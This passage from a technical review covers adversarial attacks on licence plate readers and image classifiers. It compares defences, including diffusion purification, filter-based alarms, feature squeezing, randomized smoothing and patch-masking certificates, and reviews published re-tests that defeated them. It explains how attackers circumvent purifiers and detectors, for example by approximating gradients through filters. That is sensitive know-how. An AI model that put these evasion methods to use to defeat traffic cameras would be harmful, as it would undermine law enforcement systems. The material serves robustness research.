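The most informative tests of preprocessing come from general images. Guo and colleagues tried five transformations on ImageNet: averaging over random crops, reduced colour depth, JPEG compression, total variance minimization and quilting. In one of their main experiments, the attacker knew the network's weights but did not know about the defence, so this was a fixed test. The attacks had fooled the undefended network on nearly all images. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops restored accuracy to 40–60%, compared with 76% on unaltered images, while total variance minimization and quilting restored it to 30–40%.

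Random cropping did best but would be a poor choice for plates. Each crop was 90 pixels wide, about 40% of the width of the 224-pixel image. A crop that size often shows enough to recognize a dog, but a crop covering 40% of a plate's width would cut off most of the characters.

Guo and colleagues argued that their two strongest methods, total variance minimization and quilting, would be hard to circumvent even for an attacker who knew about them. Both methods involve randomness and have no gradient that an attacker can follow. Athalye and colleagues found ways around both obstacles. A good cleaning step leaves the image almost unchanged, so they kept the step when computing the network's output but ignored it when computing the gradient:

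∇_x f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

To deal with the randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The approximation is imperfect, but it was good enough over many search steps. Even with the strongest of the five transformations, accuracy fell to zero at the smallest perturbation Guo and colleagues had considered, and the classifier gave every image in the re-test the wrong label the attackers had chosen for it.

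This weakness is hard to remove because an operator wants a cleaning step that barely alters ordinary plates, and the less it alters them, the better the attacker's approximation works. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defender carries it out. They also cite earlier evidence that combining several defences is usually not much stronger than using the best one alone.

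The same re-tests covered two early purifiers. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace an image with a more probable one within a small distance of the original. Its designers considered an attack through the whole purifier impractical because the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by approximating the gradient, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

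Defense-GAN replaces the input with a similar image that its generator can produce. On handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator could produce and the classifier still got wrong. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such images unchanged, so they contradict the assumption that perturbed images always look improbable. The real version was imprecise, which made this attack fail, and a second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

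### Re-tests of diffusion purification

DiffPure's designers tested it against an attacker who knew about the purifier. The gradient has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient without storing every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether this was the best way to attack a purifier, and pointed out that nobody had compared different attacks using the full gradient.

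*ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers concluded the adjoint attack was flawed. One replacement approximated the denoising steps more closely. Another used gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the steps and recomputes the rest, so the attack takes longer but uses the exact gradient. *ADBM* argues that tests with either replacement were still insufficient, and stresses that the attacker needs enough search steps and random samples.

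*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with PGD, the search used in adversarial training. It avoided AutoAttack because AutoAttack's version for randomized defences had sometimes done less damage to DiffPure than the standard version. The table lists its results alongside those of two of the 2018 re-tests. Images and budgets differ between rows, so the useful comparison is between the two accuracies in each row.

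| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test | Re-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest input transformation (ImageNet) | Over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| GDMP, a diffusion purifier | 90.10% | 40.97% | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* |
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 55.96% | *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* |

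Diffusion purifiers kept a substantial share of their accuracy under attack, unlike the filters and PixelDefend. But estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy fell as the attacks improved, and its long, random computation makes it difficult to search thoroughly for images that fool it. Its true robust accuracy may therefore still be well below 55.96%.

### Blur, patches and distortion

Those re-tests used noise added to the pixels, which is not how a driver would alter a plate. Nan and colleagues also tested purifiers against blur, a patch covering part of the image, and a distortion that shifts pixels sideways or up and down. They point out that an attacker could produce blur and distortion with optical film and cover part of an object with a printed patch.

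Their own method, NAPPure, estimates the clean image x and the perturbation ε together. Given the altered image x_adv, it maximizes

log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x_adv | x, ε).

The first term is high when a diffusion model rates x as similar to a real image. The second is high when the perturbation is small. The third is high when applying the perturbation to x reproduces the image from the camera, which makes the purifier less likely to produce a different object. The software adjusts x and ε in turn for 500 rounds.

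The table gives the results on 512 German traffic signs. The noise could change each pixel by 24 grey levels, and the patch measured 7 by 7 pixels in images of 32 by 32.

| Defence | Unaltered | Noise | Blur | Patch | Distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.11% | 3.12% | 57.42% | 13.67% | 1.56% |
| Adversarial training, separate network for each type | 88.28% to 92.57% | 47.85% | 61.72% | 19.92% | 19.72% |
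| DiffPure | 89.26% | 60.74% | 61.52% | 46.29% | 21.88% |
| NAPPure, type of change known | 93.36% to 94.53% | 83.20% | 86.91% | 74.22% | 51.37% |
| NAPPure, type of change unknown | 93.75% | 66.40% | 76.17% | 57.23% | 37.37% |

DiffPure was much more accurate than the undefended network under noise, but hardly better under blur. It was also about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered signs. If accuracy on each character of a plate fell by the same amount and errors were independent, the share of seven-character plates read correctly would fall from 70% to 45%.

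DiffPure did considerably better against patches on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 69.73% accuracy. Nan and colleagues explain that recognizing signs depends more on clear shape boundaries, which are disturbed by blur, patches and distortion. Recognizing plate characters also depends on such boundaries, so the results on signs are probably the better guide for plates.

The advantage of NAPPure over the other methods is less certain than the table suggests. The version with the best results is given the type of change to undo, information a roadside camera wouldn't have. Even the other version has to handle only the four types its designers prepared it for. Every patch was in the centre of the image, where NAPPure starts searching for one. The result for adversarial training against patches also looks weak, since Rao and colleagues reached 89.4% on traffic signs with slightly larger patches, although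 theirs had to stay out of the centre.

The attack may also have been too weak. Nan and colleagues attacked each defence with knowledge of its weights, using a single gradient method. Under noise of up to eight grey levels on CIFAR-10, they measured 79.10% accuracy for DiffPure, higher than its designers had claimed. They used a newer diffusion model in it, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a purifier that runs for 500 rounds is at least as hard to attack properly as the original DiffPure.

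NAPPure also needs careful tuning. Two weights control how strongly it penalizes large perturbations and how closely it must reproduce the input. On distorted signs, accuracy was 57% with the best setting tested and 4% with the worst. Too low a penalty introduced new distortions while removing the old ones, and too high a penalty left part of the original distortion in place. A vendor would have to choose the weights before knowing what attackers will try. Every plate, attacked or not, would also have to go through all 500 rounds before the recognizer could read it.

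## Detecting a perturbed plate by comparing two readings

A plate reader with a filter can read every plate twice, once as the camera recorded it and once after filtering. The two readings should nearly agree on an ordinary plate. If the plate has been perturbed, the filter may remove the perturbation and change the reading, so a large disagreement is a sign of tampering. Researchers usually call this check a detector, but we call it an alarm here because a plate reader already has a detector that locates the plate.

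Alarms suit plates well because a person can still read a perturbed plate, so an operator can have someone read the flagged images. But ordinary plates can also set off the alarm, and an attacker who knows about it can look for a perturbation that changes both readings in the same way.

### Shen's disagreement score

Shen added an alarm of this kind to HyperLPR in 2024, using images from CCPD2019, a public collection of more than 250,000 photographs of Chinese plates. Most of the images Shen used came from the subset photographed in ordinary conditions.

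The defence also trains the recognizer with L2 regularization, which adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps the weights small and is meant to make the reading less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Shen writes that training adjusts λ by gradient descent along with the weights. Taken literally, this would remove the penalty, because a smaller λ always gives a smaller loss.

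The recognizer reads the cropped plate before and after a 3 by 3 median filter. For each character position n it outputs a list of probabilities, p₁[n] before filtering and p₂[n] after. The disagreement score is

D = Σ_n ‖p₁[n] − p₂[n]‖ + 0.5 · c,

where ‖…‖ is the Euclidean distance and c is the number of characters that the recognizer reads differently after filtering.

Suppose a perturbed plate has one character that the recognizer reads as B before filtering (0.7, with 0.3 for 8) and as 8 afterwards (0.8, with 0.2 for B). The distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and the changed character adds 0.5. If the other six characters stay the same, D is about 1.21. Suppose also that on a dirty plate, filtering moves 0.2 of the probability from the correct character to another one in all seven positions, but changes no reading. Each position contributes 0.28, so D is about 1.98, which makes the dirty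 plate look more suspicious than the perturbed one. Shen observes errors of this kind, in which the alarm may flag plates that are hard to read because of their surroundings and may miss weak attacks.

If D exceeds a threshold, the system outputs the reading of the filtered image. Otherwise, it outputs the reading of the original.

| Reading of the original | Reading after filtering | Final output |
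| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong if the alarm stays silent |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong if the alarm goes off |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong in either case |

An attacker who only wants a wrong reading therefore doesn't have to avoid the alarm. A perturbation that makes both readings wrong is enough, even if they differ so much that D is very high.

Shen doesn't give the threshold, but its value matters. If the two strings differ by even one character, D is at least 0.5. With a threshold below 0.5, the system would therefore always output the same string as a recognizer that filters every image, and the alarm would have no effect on the reading.

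### Results on HyperLPR

Shen perturbed the cropped plates with PGD, pasted them back into the photographs and had the system locate the plates again. HyperLPR correctly read 77% of the unaltered images and 22% of the perturbed ones without the defence, and 82% and 68% with it. The alarm classified 73% of the images correctly and detected 69% of the perturbed ones (its recall).

The rise from 22% to 68% is large but hard to interpret, because Shen doesn't state the perturbation budget. Shen also doesn't report how many images the test used, or whether a reading counts as correct only if the whole plate is right.

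The undefended version's accuracy of only 77% on unaltered plates is also puzzling, because Shen gives HyperLPR's usual accuracy as 95% to 97%, in line with what Chen and colleagues measured. Even the defended version falls well short of those figures. The five-point gain may therefore partly reflect better training of a poorly trained network.

Shen credits regularization for this gain, and both regularization and the filter for the gain on perturbed plates. No experiment measures their effects separately. Testing the recognizer with neither, with each alone and with both would show whether the filter accounts for most of the gain on perturbed plates. If it does, an operator could skip the retraining.

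PGD perturbed the crop before the filter was applied, so the attack was not adapted to the filter. Most of the remaining errors were in the province abbreviation at the start of the plate and in similar-looking letters. Most CCPD2019 plates come from Anhui province, which Shen says limits how well the network works elsewhere.

### How many alarms would be false

Accuracy and recall together imply how often the alarm flags an unaltered plate, provided that we know what share of the test images was perturbed. Shen doesn't give this share, so assume that it was half. If f is the share of unaltered plates that the alarm flags, then

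0.73 = ½ · 0.69 + ½ · (1 − f),

which gives f = 0.23. Shen may have used "accuracy" to mean precision, the share of flagged images that really were perturbed. In that case f would be about 0.26. Either way, the alarm flags roughly a quarter of unaltered plates.

Suppose a camera reads 10,000 plates a day, one of them perturbed. With f = 0.23, the alarm flags about 2,300 ordinary plates and has a 69% chance of flagging the perturbed one. Only about one flagged plate in 3,300 is perturbed. At ten seconds per image, a person would need more than six hours a day to check them all.

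False alarms would still be common if the split were not even. If a fifth of the test images were perturbed, f would be 26%, and if four fifths were, it would be 11%, or about 1,100 false alarms a day. All these figures also assume that conditions on the road are like those in the test set. Bad conditions can set off the alarm, and most of the test images were taken in good ones, so the rate on a real road could well be higher.

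False alarms do little harm if the system only uses alarms to choose between the two readings, because the filtered reading of an ordinary plate is often right too. They become a serious problem when the operator sends flagged plates for manual checks or treats the drivers as suspects.

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 14,500 unaltered plates. Showing with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is this low would take a test on about 43,500 unaltered plates with no false alarms. CCPD2019 is large enough for such a test.

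A camera that records the same vehicles every day could flag a vehicle only after repeated alarms. If errors were independent from day to day, only about six of 10,000 ordinary vehicles would set off the alarm on five days in a row, but a vehicle with a perturbed plate would have only a 16% chance of doing so. Dirt or a bent plate can also last for weeks, so more ordinary vehicles would be flagged than this calculation suggests.

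### FIAD, an alarm tested against eleven attacks

A second method for detecting attacks on plate readers examines the recognizer's internal workings instead of comparing two readings. *Adversarial detection based on feature invariant in license plate recognition systems* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls this method FIAD. It checks properties that stay stable for unaltered plates and treats a departure from them as a sign of attack. One of these is local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses an input's nearest neighbours to estimate the number of directions in which similar inputs vary. FIAD is unsupervised, so it doesn't need labelled examples of attacks.

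Zhu and colleagues installed FIAD in HyperLPR and EasyPR and tested it on CCPD images with eleven types of attack. They report that it detected all eleven types with 99% accuracy and had a lower false-positive rate than four other detectors. This result is far better than Shen's, and the test covered a wider range of attacks.

The abstract doesn't give the false-positive rate. If half the test images were perturbed, 99% accuracy would be consistent with any rate from 0%, if every error was a missed attack, to 2%, if every error was a false alarm. A rate of 1% would perhaps be manageable, but the camera in the example would still raise 100 false alarms for its one perturbed plate.

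Testing against eleven types of attack also isn't an adaptive test unless at least one of them was aimed at FIAD, and the abstract mentions none that was. Such a test is worth having because in 2018 Athalye and colleagues defeated a number of defences, including an earlier detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

### Feature squeezing and its re-tests

Comparing readings before and after filtering comes from earlier work on general image classification. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compared a network's output on an image with its outputs on several simplified versions, some with fewer colours and some smoothed. For each version, they added up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's, which gives a score from 0 to 2, and they used the highest score. They set the detection threshold so that no more than 5% of unaltered training images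 exceeded it.

| Images | Successful attacks detected | Unaltered images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (small handwritten digits) | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 8.33% |

None of these attacks was designed to evade the alarm. Xu and colleagues also recognized the base-rate problem: most real inputs are harmless, so an alarm with high accuracy but many false positives would be useless for many security tasks.

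One of their tests is directly relevant to Shen's design. They used a 3 by 3 median filter on its own against the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random starting point. The filter detected only 10.6% of successful attacks on MNIST, 25.0% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on ImageNet, but it did much better against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. Shen likewise suspects that weak changes in many places get past the defence. The higher recall in Shen's test may simply reflect a lower threshold, since that alarm flagged about 23% of unaltered plates instead of 5%.

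A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against a stronger attack. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) write in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that this version of the detector compared the original image only with a smoothed one, as Shen's alarm does.

He et al. then attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. They ran two copies of the network, one with a median filter in front, and searched for a perturbation that fooled both, keeping only results that scored below the detection threshold. The search succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for unaltered images.

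The median filter alone did little to stop the attack. He and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Fooling the network on MNIST took an average distortion of 1.38 without a filter, 1.29 with a 3 by 3 filter and 0.612 with a 5 by 5 filter. The larger filter made the attack easier, perhaps because it had already erased part of the digit.

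Xu and colleagues objected that this attack had no limit on how much it could change each pixel. On their own MNIST network, with a much stricter threshold, it succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when they capped the change at 0.3 of the brightness range. Their objection is fair, but they seem to have applied the cap by clipping perturbations that the search had found without it. A search that applied the cap from the start, as PGD does, might have found better ones. Varying the filter at random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but computing the attack against three versions of the filter at once raised it back to 46.5%.

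Feature squeezing failed on photographs even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) ran standard attacks at stronger settings. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, a multi-step gradient attack had a 100% success rate with changes of about 18 grey levels per pixel. On MNIST, the same attack needed changes of 90% of the full pixel range, which visibly damaged the digits.

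Plates resemble MNIST images more than CIFAR-10 images because they have dark and light areas with sharp edges. Feature squeezing suits such images particularly well, as He and colleagues note, so it might work better on clean, close plates than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, at least against faint noise. A distant plate in poor light has lower contrast and loses much of this advantage.

### Ten alarms and an attacker who knows them

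The same weakness affects alarms that don't use filters. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten alarms from seven papers and defeated all of them. Six were much less effective than claimed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew about them, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images.

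The attack was simple to set up when the alarm was itself a neural network. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the alarm into one network with an extra class for "perturbed". A standard attack can then search for an image that this network assigns to a wrong class other than "perturbed", which fools the classifier without setting off the alarm. The table shows four of the alarms, with distortion measured as before.

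| How the alarm or filter works | Result when the attacker was unaware of it | Distortion needed without it | Distortion needed when the attacker knew it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second network examines the image (MNIST) | 98% detected | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network examines the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random parts of the network are switched off to see whether the answer changes (MNIST) | 75% detected | 2.05 | 3.68 |
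| A 3 by 3 averaging filter (MNIST) | 80% no longer misclassified | 2.05 | No increase |

The random method resisted attack best. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed on most images, but a second attack with a different search goal succeeded on 98%.

One detector worked on MNIST because the margins of MNIST images are almost always completely black, and ordinary attacks left faint traces there. An attacker could evade it by leaving the margins unchanged, and it detected nothing on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such margins. A detector trained on plate photographs from one city or one camera model could likewise depend on incidental features of those photographs.

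Combining several detectors gives limited extra protection. He et al. combined three on CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of them detected a perturbation. The distortion needed to evade detection rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see. Perturbations computed against one detector often fooled the others.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks an alarm catches when it flags 1% of unaltered images, because a useless alarm can still have high accuracy. Shen's 73% figure needs this context.

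### Why detection is almost as hard as correct reading

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier it can be to detect a perturbed plate than to read it correctly. Suppose a system reads an unaltered plate correctly and, for every perturbation up to size ε, either still reads it correctly or raises an alarm. Then one can build a system without an alarm that reads the plate correctly under every perturbation up to ε/2.

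1. Take a plate image z that differs from the original x by at most ε/2.
2. If the alarm is silent on z, output the reading. It is correct, because z is within ε of x.
3. If the alarm goes off, search for an image w within ε/2 of z on which it is silent. There must be one, because x itself qualifies.
4. Output the reading of w. Since w is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, that reading is also correct.

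The proof gives a way to check claims about alarms, but it doesn't produce a better plate reader because the search in step 3 is far too slow to use in practice. If an alarm could never be fooled by marks of up to 40 pixels on a crop, there would also be a recognizer that reads every such plate correctly through marks of up to 20 pixels.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Weak testing is a more likely explanation than 12 unnoticed breakthroughs, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

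The theorem assumes that the system handles every perturbation within the budget, so it does not rule out alarms that catch careless attackers. It also does not rule out sending doubtful plates to a person, who can read them without solving the problem that the network fails to solve.

Some newer work on alarms accounts for what the attacker knows. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses attacks designed to fool the classifier and avoid the alarm at the same time, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that a weak attack isn't mistaken for a good alarm. Shen's defence would be easy to test in this way because HyperLPR's weights are public and He and colleagues have already shown how to search for perturbations through a median filter. A tester would search for one perturbation that makes HyperLPR misread the plate both before and after filtering, first ignoring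 D and then keeping D below the threshold.

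## Masking and random noise with a guarantee

Most of the defences described so far lost accuracy under more careful attacks. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the output for a given input. Two well-known methods provide certificates for large image classifiers. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, and certified masking reads the image repeatedly with different parts covered. On plates, randomized smoothing guarantees the output only against very faint perturbations, and certified masking is hard to apply because a hidden character usually can't be worked out from the others.

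### What a certificate proves

Let C(h) be the share of test plates that a reader h reads correctly and with a certificate. Then

C(h) ≤ R(h) ≤ R_a(h),

where R(h) and R_a(h) are, as before, the robust accuracy and the accuracy under one particular attack. Certificates therefore provide the lower bound that attacks can't.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, measured both bounds for their masking defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 77.2% under a short attack that tried one place for a printed patch, and 69.9% under a longer one that tried ten. A better attack might lower the 69.9%, but no attack with patches of the permitted size can push accuracy below the certified 63.6%.

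A certificate proves that the reading is stable, but a stable reading can still be wrong. It covers only the stated budget, so a proof about faint noise doesn't apply to mud. A certificate for the recognizer also doesn't cover errors by the detector. Most methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify a reading that no attack within the budget could change.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

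Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, which outputs the class that f is most likely to give after random noise is added:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + ε) = c).

The noise ε is Gaussian and independent for every pixel value, with standard deviation σ. If f gives the majority class with probability p, no perturbation smaller than

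R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output of g. Size is again the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

In the proof, the classifier that a perturbation δ harms most, of all those that give the majority class with probability p, has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Adding δ lowers its probability of giving that class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

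Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

An uncertified reading needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a reading took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can disrupt the system by causing such abstentions, using a perturbation just inside the certified radius that nearly ties the vote.

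### From one character to a whole plate

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes that a classifier with several outputs can be treated as several independent classifiers. A recognizer with one classifier per position can therefore take a separate vote for each character from the same noisy copies. The whole reading is guaranteed to stay the same only within the smallest of the seven radii. If six characters have p = 0.99 and the seventh has p = 0.90, then with σ = 0.25 the radius for the plate is 0.32, although the other six characters are safe up to 0.58.

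If each character's certificate has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of seven is false can be as high as 0.7%. To keep this combined chance to at most 0.1%, the software has to limit each certificate's chance of being false to a seventh of 0.1%.

A CTC recognizer has no fixed character positions, because one added character shifts all the later ones. It can vote on complete strings instead. If each character is right in 99% of the noisy copies and errors are independent, the whole string is right in only 93% of them, and the radius drops from 0.58 to 0.37.

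### What a radius of 0.58 covers

A colour crop of 94 by 24 pixels has 6,768 values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 for every character, the radius is 0.58. The table compares this radius with some possible changes to the crop.

| Change to the crop | Size | Within the radius of 0.58? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every value by 1.8 grey levels | 0.58 | Just at the limit |
| Every value by 8 grey levels | 2.58 | No |
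| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| Nine pixels darkened by 150 levels | 3.06 | No |

Nine pixels are about 0.4% of the crop, the same share that Chen and colleagues changed with their dark marks. The certificate covers faint noise, but not dirt that turns even one pixel from white to black.

More samples wouldn't help much. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same reading, the radius with σ = 0.25 would be only about 0.95. Larger radii need stronger noise, which makes the images harder to read. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At a radius of 3.0, with σ = 1, they certified 12% and accuracy fell to 44%.

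Plates are at a further disadvantage because the crops are small. A σ of 0.25 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels to every value. Cohen and colleagues show that a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels remains recognizable under noise that makes the same picture unrecognizable at 56 by 56. The crop in the example has fewer pixels than the smaller picture.

### The nearest thing to a certified plate recognizer

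No plate recognizer with a certificate appears to have been published, though a little-known one may exist. The closest work is on text in photographs. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) names number plates as an application, but none of its six test datasets consists of plates.

Their method starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and, without using random noise, computes upper and lower limits for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the correct character scores higher than all others throughout these limits, no change within the budget can make the network misread it.

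A CTC recognizer needs another step, because the symbol in a slice can change without changing the string. The software lists the symbols that could win in each slice. If any slice has more than three, at least one of them must alter the string, so certification fails. Otherwise the software decodes every combination of these symbols and checks that all give the same string.

Shao and colleagues certified small networks on the first 200 correctly read images in each of six collections. The table gives the lowest and highest share certified among the collections. The conversion to grey levels assumes pixel values from 0 to 1.

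| Largest change per pixel | CTC recognizer | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 grey levels | 94.5% to 99.5% | 95.5% to 98.5% |
| 0.8 grey levels | 56.5% to 89.5% | 58.5% to 87.0% |
| 1.3 grey levels | 18.0% to 59.0% | 41.0% to 74.5% |
| 2.6 grey levels | Not reported | 11.5% to 41.5% |

The vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and predicts all characters in parallel, did better at larger budgets. The CTC recognizer processes its slices in sequence, and the computed limits loosen at each step. The share of texts certified for this recognizer dropped noticeably when they were longer than nine characters, so a seven-character plate should be manageable. Certification took 49 seconds per image for the CTC recognizer and 14 for the transformer.

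Adversarial training considerably raised the share of inputs certified, with some loss of accuracy. The perturbation budgets are still far below the eight grey levels common in tests of adversarial training.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser is designed for marks. It assumes the attacker can place one patch of limited size anywhere and fill it with any pattern, and that the defender knows the largest possible size. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The method then works as follows.

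1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify it every time. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. If they don't, note the majority answer and every mask that led to a different one.
3. For each of these dissenting masks, add every mask in the set as a second one and classify again. If the answer stays the same throughout, output it.
4. If no dissenting answer survives, output the majority answer.

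A dissenting answer that passes step 3 probably came from a mask that covered the patch, because the second masks then hide only parts of a clean image. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and probably change the answer.

The guarantee holds if the classifier is right on the unaltered image under every possible pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. At least one first mask covers it and gives the correct answer, so the first masks can't all give the same wrong answer. A wrong dissenting answer fails step 3, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is a dissenting one, it passes step 3, and if it is the majority answer, step 4 outputs it.

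Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a photograph of 224 by 224, their formula gives masks of 64 by 64, four times the area of the patch. With fewer masks, each would have to be larger. The table shows their results for a vision transformer, with and without training on images that had random parts covered.

| Images | Patch, share of image | Accuracy on unaltered images, with mask training | Certified, with mask training | Certified, without it |
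| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, 102 kinds | 2% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 77.5% |
| House-number digits | 2.4% | 97.8% | 71.7% | 18.4% |

On ImageNet, the best earlier method had certified only 26.0% of images. This defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point, but it took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as the undefended network. With only four masks, it took 79 milliseconds and certified 44.3%.

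Several small marks are harder to handle than one large one. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each. Allowing a 1% patch to be any rectangle instead of a square lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Scattered mud or a long scratch would therefore require a larger set of masks and leave fewer plates certified.

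### Images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates come from unaltered test images with known labels. They estimate how the system will perform, but an operator can't use them to decide whether to trust the reading of the next car, whose plate may already carry a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that checking whether any pair of masks changes the answer on the incoming image can't solve this problem for successful attacks on certifiable images. Covering the patch restores the correct answer, which differs from the wrong answer on the unmasked image, so the test fails.

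MRCert chooses how many masks to use based on whether masking changes the answer. If no pair of masks changes it, MRCert outputs the unmasked answer, and certifies it if no three masks change it either. Otherwise it searches for a single mask after which no two further masks change the answer. It outputs the answer under that mask, and certifies it if some single mask gives an answer that no three further masks can change. If this search also fails, MRCert makes a last search for a suitable pair of masks but gives no certificate.

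The table shows results on unaltered ImageNet photographs for patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT-CrossCert combines votes from partial views of an image. The last column gives the share of images that would still receive a correct answer and a certificate after any attack with one such patch.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified | Certified even after an attack |
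| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |

With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the last figure falls to 15.6% for MRCert and 12.1% for VOT-CrossCert. Zhou and colleagues also ran a real attack on 500 photographs. Among the patched images the undefended network got wrong, MRCert gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger. PatchCURE certified none of them, though it often recovered the correct answer.

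MRCert's guarantee holds only if an incoming image has at most one patch of the expected size. Even then, a certified answer can be wrong if the network would have misclassified the unaltered image. Certifying all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Why masking suits plates badly

A dog in a photograph is usually still recognizable when a mask hides its head, because the legs, tail and fur remain visible. But each character on a licence plate appears in only one place. If a mask hides one character on a seven-character plate, the other six reveal little or nothing about it, leaving up to 36 candidates (26 letters and ten digits).

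The results on house numbers suggest this too. The digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs both come in ten classes, and the network was about equally accurate on unaltered images of each. But it certified far fewer digits, especially without training on masked images. If each of the seven characters on a plate independently had a 71.7% chance of being certified, only about 10% of plates would have all seven certified.

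The masks on a plate would also be large compared with the characters. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on HyperLPR's crop of 160 by 40, Xiang and colleagues' formula gives masks of 22 by 20 pixels if the defender uses 36 of them, in 12 columns and three rows. Each mask is about as wide as a character and half as high. Two masks, one above the other, can hide a whole character, so hardly any plate would pass the test with pairs of masks. Masks could be as small as the patch if the defender used one for each of the patch's 4,681 possible positions, but certifying a plate would then require reading it under about 11 million pairs.

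PatchCleanser might introduce errors on unaltered plates if it worked character by character. Suppose one mask hides a 7, and the recognizer always reads a blank space as 1. Adding further masks doesn't change the 1, so the method would accept it as correct in step 3.

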